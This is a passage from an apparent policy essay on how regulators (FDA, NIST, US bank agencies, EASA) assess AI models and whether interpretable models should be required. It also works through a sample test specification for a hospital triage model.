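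Generative AI is harder to fit into this system because its inputs are open-ended. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use it, which is not draft guidance and doesn't commit the agency to any approach. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA is considering an assessment modelled on the training of doctors, with a test of knowledge and safety followed by evidence from real or realistic clinical use. The FDA's paper also discusses how to weigh two errors in triage, rating a patient's case as less urgent than it is or as more urgent.

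### NIST and bank models

The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, asks organisations to document how far a system's performance holds beyond the conditions it was developed under, to explain the model, and to interpret its output in context. It acknowledges that accuracy and interpretability may conflict. It sets no tolerance for risk, so organisations can use it to list what to check but must set the pass thresholds themselves.

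The Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (April 2026) for American banks, replacing guidance from 2011. It recommends more rigorous testing for more complex and important models. The tests may include out-of-time testing, which uses data from a period not covered by the development data. Banks should then compare predictions with real outcomes and monitor whether changes in clients or markets have made a model worse. Each bank sets its own performance thresholds.

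The guidance includes interpretability measures and comparison with other models among the ways to check whether a model's design is sound. It also treats complexity as a source of risk, which gives banks a mild reason to prefer simpler models. But the guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticize a bank just for failing to follow it, although they may still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. It also excludes generative and agentic AI. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the other agencies, announces a planned request for information about banks' use of those systems.

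### European aviation

In a paper for a September 2026 conference, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) asks for evidence that a system works safely within its declared operating domain, including in abnormal and edge-case conditions. It suggests that authorities ask applicants what the system should not be used for and how they will detect drift in the data. EASA also says that explanations should suit the safety context. The human role has to be realistic, and EASA warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough.

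Much of this is still in preparation. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications in response to the AI Act, and in June 2026 it opened a ten-week consultation on wider technical guidance. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticises EASA's framework for giving developers little help in turning assumptions about a whole system into an operational design domain for its neural network. For example, a developer might know that an aircraft will land in fog but still have to decide which fog densities the training images must cover.

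### Should the law require interpretable models?

These rules require information, oversight or explanation, all of which a supplier can try to provide for a black box. None of them requires the supplier to use an interpretable model instead when one performs as well.

Rudin has proposed a stricter rule for certain high-stakes decisions, under which nobody could deploy a black box if an interpretable model performed equally well. *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable* (Guillaud, 2026) reports a similar proposal from the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril, who, like Rudin, thinks interpretable models are hard to sell. If they are right, companies will keep selling black boxes even where an interpretable model would do, and only a rule would change that. Such a rule should not reduce accuracy for patients, since it applies only when performance is equal, and it would give doctors a chance to find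 errors like the asthma term. The ECA, which represents European pilots, goes further. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it considers systems whose decisions people can't understand or trace unsuitable for some uses in aviation, whether or not an interpretable model performs equally well.

The main difficulty is deciding what "equal" means. Suppose two models are equally accurate overall, but on 10% of patients one is right and the other wrong. Estimating the difference in their accuracy to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 3,800 test patients ($1.96^2 \times 0.10 / 0.01^2$). Many hospitals have less data than that for a rare disease. A supplier could also avoid the rule by training a poor interpretable model for the comparison. Two models that tie at one hospital may perform very differently at another, so a regulator would also have to specify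 which shifts to test.

A rule would also need a definition of "interpretable" that excludes additive models with too many terms to read. There is little evidence that people make better decisions with readable models. *Investing in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness* reports that many people put accuracy before interpretability when the stakes are high. That preference is not an objection to the proposed rule, because the rule covers cases where the two don't conflict.

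Rudin's weaker proposal would require companies to report the accuracy of interpretable models alongside that of their black box. This avoids some of these problems, because a regulator would not have to decide whether two models performed equally well, and competitors could challenge a weak comparison. It seems a sensible first step for tabular data, where interpretable models are often about as accurate as black boxes. The stricter rule would also be easiest to apply to tabular data, and would seldom affect image or language models until interpretable versions become more accurate.

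### A specification for a triage model

Suppose five hospitals want a model that flags patients who need urgent care, defined as resuscitation, emergency surgery or intensive care within 24 hours. The developer has training data from three of the hospitals, and a nurse will make each decision. The thresholds below are invented, and a real hospital would have to justify its own.

| Clause | Requirement | Test | Can present methods verify it? |
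|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Domain | No score for children, unlisted hospitals or missing vital signs | 1,000 artificial records that break these limits, none of which may get a score | Yes, for the listed limits |
| 2. Accuracy | Miss at most 5% of urgent patients and flag at most 30% of others | 1,000 new patients of each kind from the three training hospitals, with at most 38 misses and 275 false flags | Yes |
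| 3. Named shifts | Miss at most 8% of urgent patients at each of the other two hospitals and in a later year, and at most 10% in any listed group | 1,000 urgent patients for each shift, with at most 65 misses, and a separate test for each group | Yes, for these shifts and groups |
| 4. Other shifts | Raise an alarm within seven days of any change that pushes misses above 8% | Replay past changes, such as an epidemic or new equipment | No |
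| 5. Explanation | Show the nurse every term in the score, and help her overrule at least 10 percentage points more of the wrong scores | Recalculate 10,000 scores, with no mismatches, then compare nurses who see the terms with nurses who see only the score | Yes, for an additive model |
| 6. Reasons | Contain no terms that reflect past treatment rather than illness | Two doctors review every term and may leave none unexplained | No |

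Clause 2 needs two limits because a model that flagged everyone would never miss an urgent patient. The test allows 38 misses rather than 50 so that a model that really misses 5% of urgent patients has only about a 4% chance of passing.

Small groups make clause 3 harder to test. If a group has only 100 urgent patients and the limit is 10%, the same approach allows at most 4 misses. A good model that misses 5% of these patients would then fail the test more than half the time. The hospitals can collect more cases or accept a less certain result, but they should choose before they see the data. Like worst-group accuracy, this clause covers only the groups that someone listed.

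Nobody can verify clause 4 in advance, because replaying past changes leaves out the ones that have never happened. An ordinary conformal guarantee would not cover unforeseen changes either. Quick feedback doesn't solve the problem. If a hospital has 50 urgent patients a week and sets an alarm for six or more misses in a week, the alarm will go off by chance about twice a year at a miss rate of 5%. If the rate rises to 12%, it will go off in only about 56% of weeks. Outcomes can also change once the hospital uses the model, since prompt treatment may keep a flagged patient out of intensive care and make a correct flag look wrong.

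The hospitals could replace clause 4 with a weaker promise that they can check. For instance, the supplier could report the miss rate every month and switch the model off if it misses more than 20 of 200 consecutive urgent patients. The hospitals would detect some harmful changes late, but everyone would know what the supplier had promised.

Clause 6 can't be verified either, because doctors may not recognise every misleading term. Their review is still worth doing, but the contract should describe it as a review, not as proof that the model has no shortcuts.

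### When the requirements conflict

Suppose the developer offers an additive model and a black box. Of 1,000 urgent patients at one of the new hospitals, the additive model misses 70 and the black box misses 45. The additive model fails clause 3, and the black box can't meet clause 5, so neither satisfies the specification.

One solution is to shrink the domain. If the additive model passes every test at the three original hospitals, those hospitals can use it while the developer collects data from the other two. She may also find that a missing feature or an interaction explains the gap.

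If the hospitals have to choose now, they should compare what happens after the nurse has seen the score. If a model misses $m$ patients and nurses catch a share $c$ of those misses, the number of urgent patients still missed is

$$m(1-c).$$

Suppose the nurses in clause 5's experiment catch 40% of the additive model's misses when they can see its terms, and 10% of the black box's misses when they see only its score. That leaves 42 missed patients with the additive model and about 41 with the black box. With so small a difference, the hospitals could reasonably prefer the model they can inspect and edit. But if the black box missed only 20 patients at first, 18 would remain, and nurses would have to catch 74% of the additive model's misses to match it. The black box with closer monitoring would then be the better choice, unless the hospitals had strong reasons to expect shifts that the test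 did not cover.

The comparison should also count the correct flags that nurses overrule, and use patients from the new hospitals. A nurse who catches errors well under familiar conditions may miss them when the patients change.

Clauses 2 and 6 can conflict too. Removing a term that reflects past treatment may raise the miss rate in the historical data, as with the asthma term, so the accuracy limit would give the supplier a reason to keep it. The contract could accept a lower score on historical data when a documented edit causes it, and require a separate test on patients whose treatment did not depend on the edited feature, if there are enough of them.

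Methods meant to improve reliability can make explanations worse. According to *Investing in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness*, adversarial training can lead a model to rely on patterns that people can't perceive, although in image models it often makes saliency maps follow the outlines of objects more closely. The supplier should therefore repeat the tests for clauses 5 and 6 after every retraining, even if the new version is more accurate.
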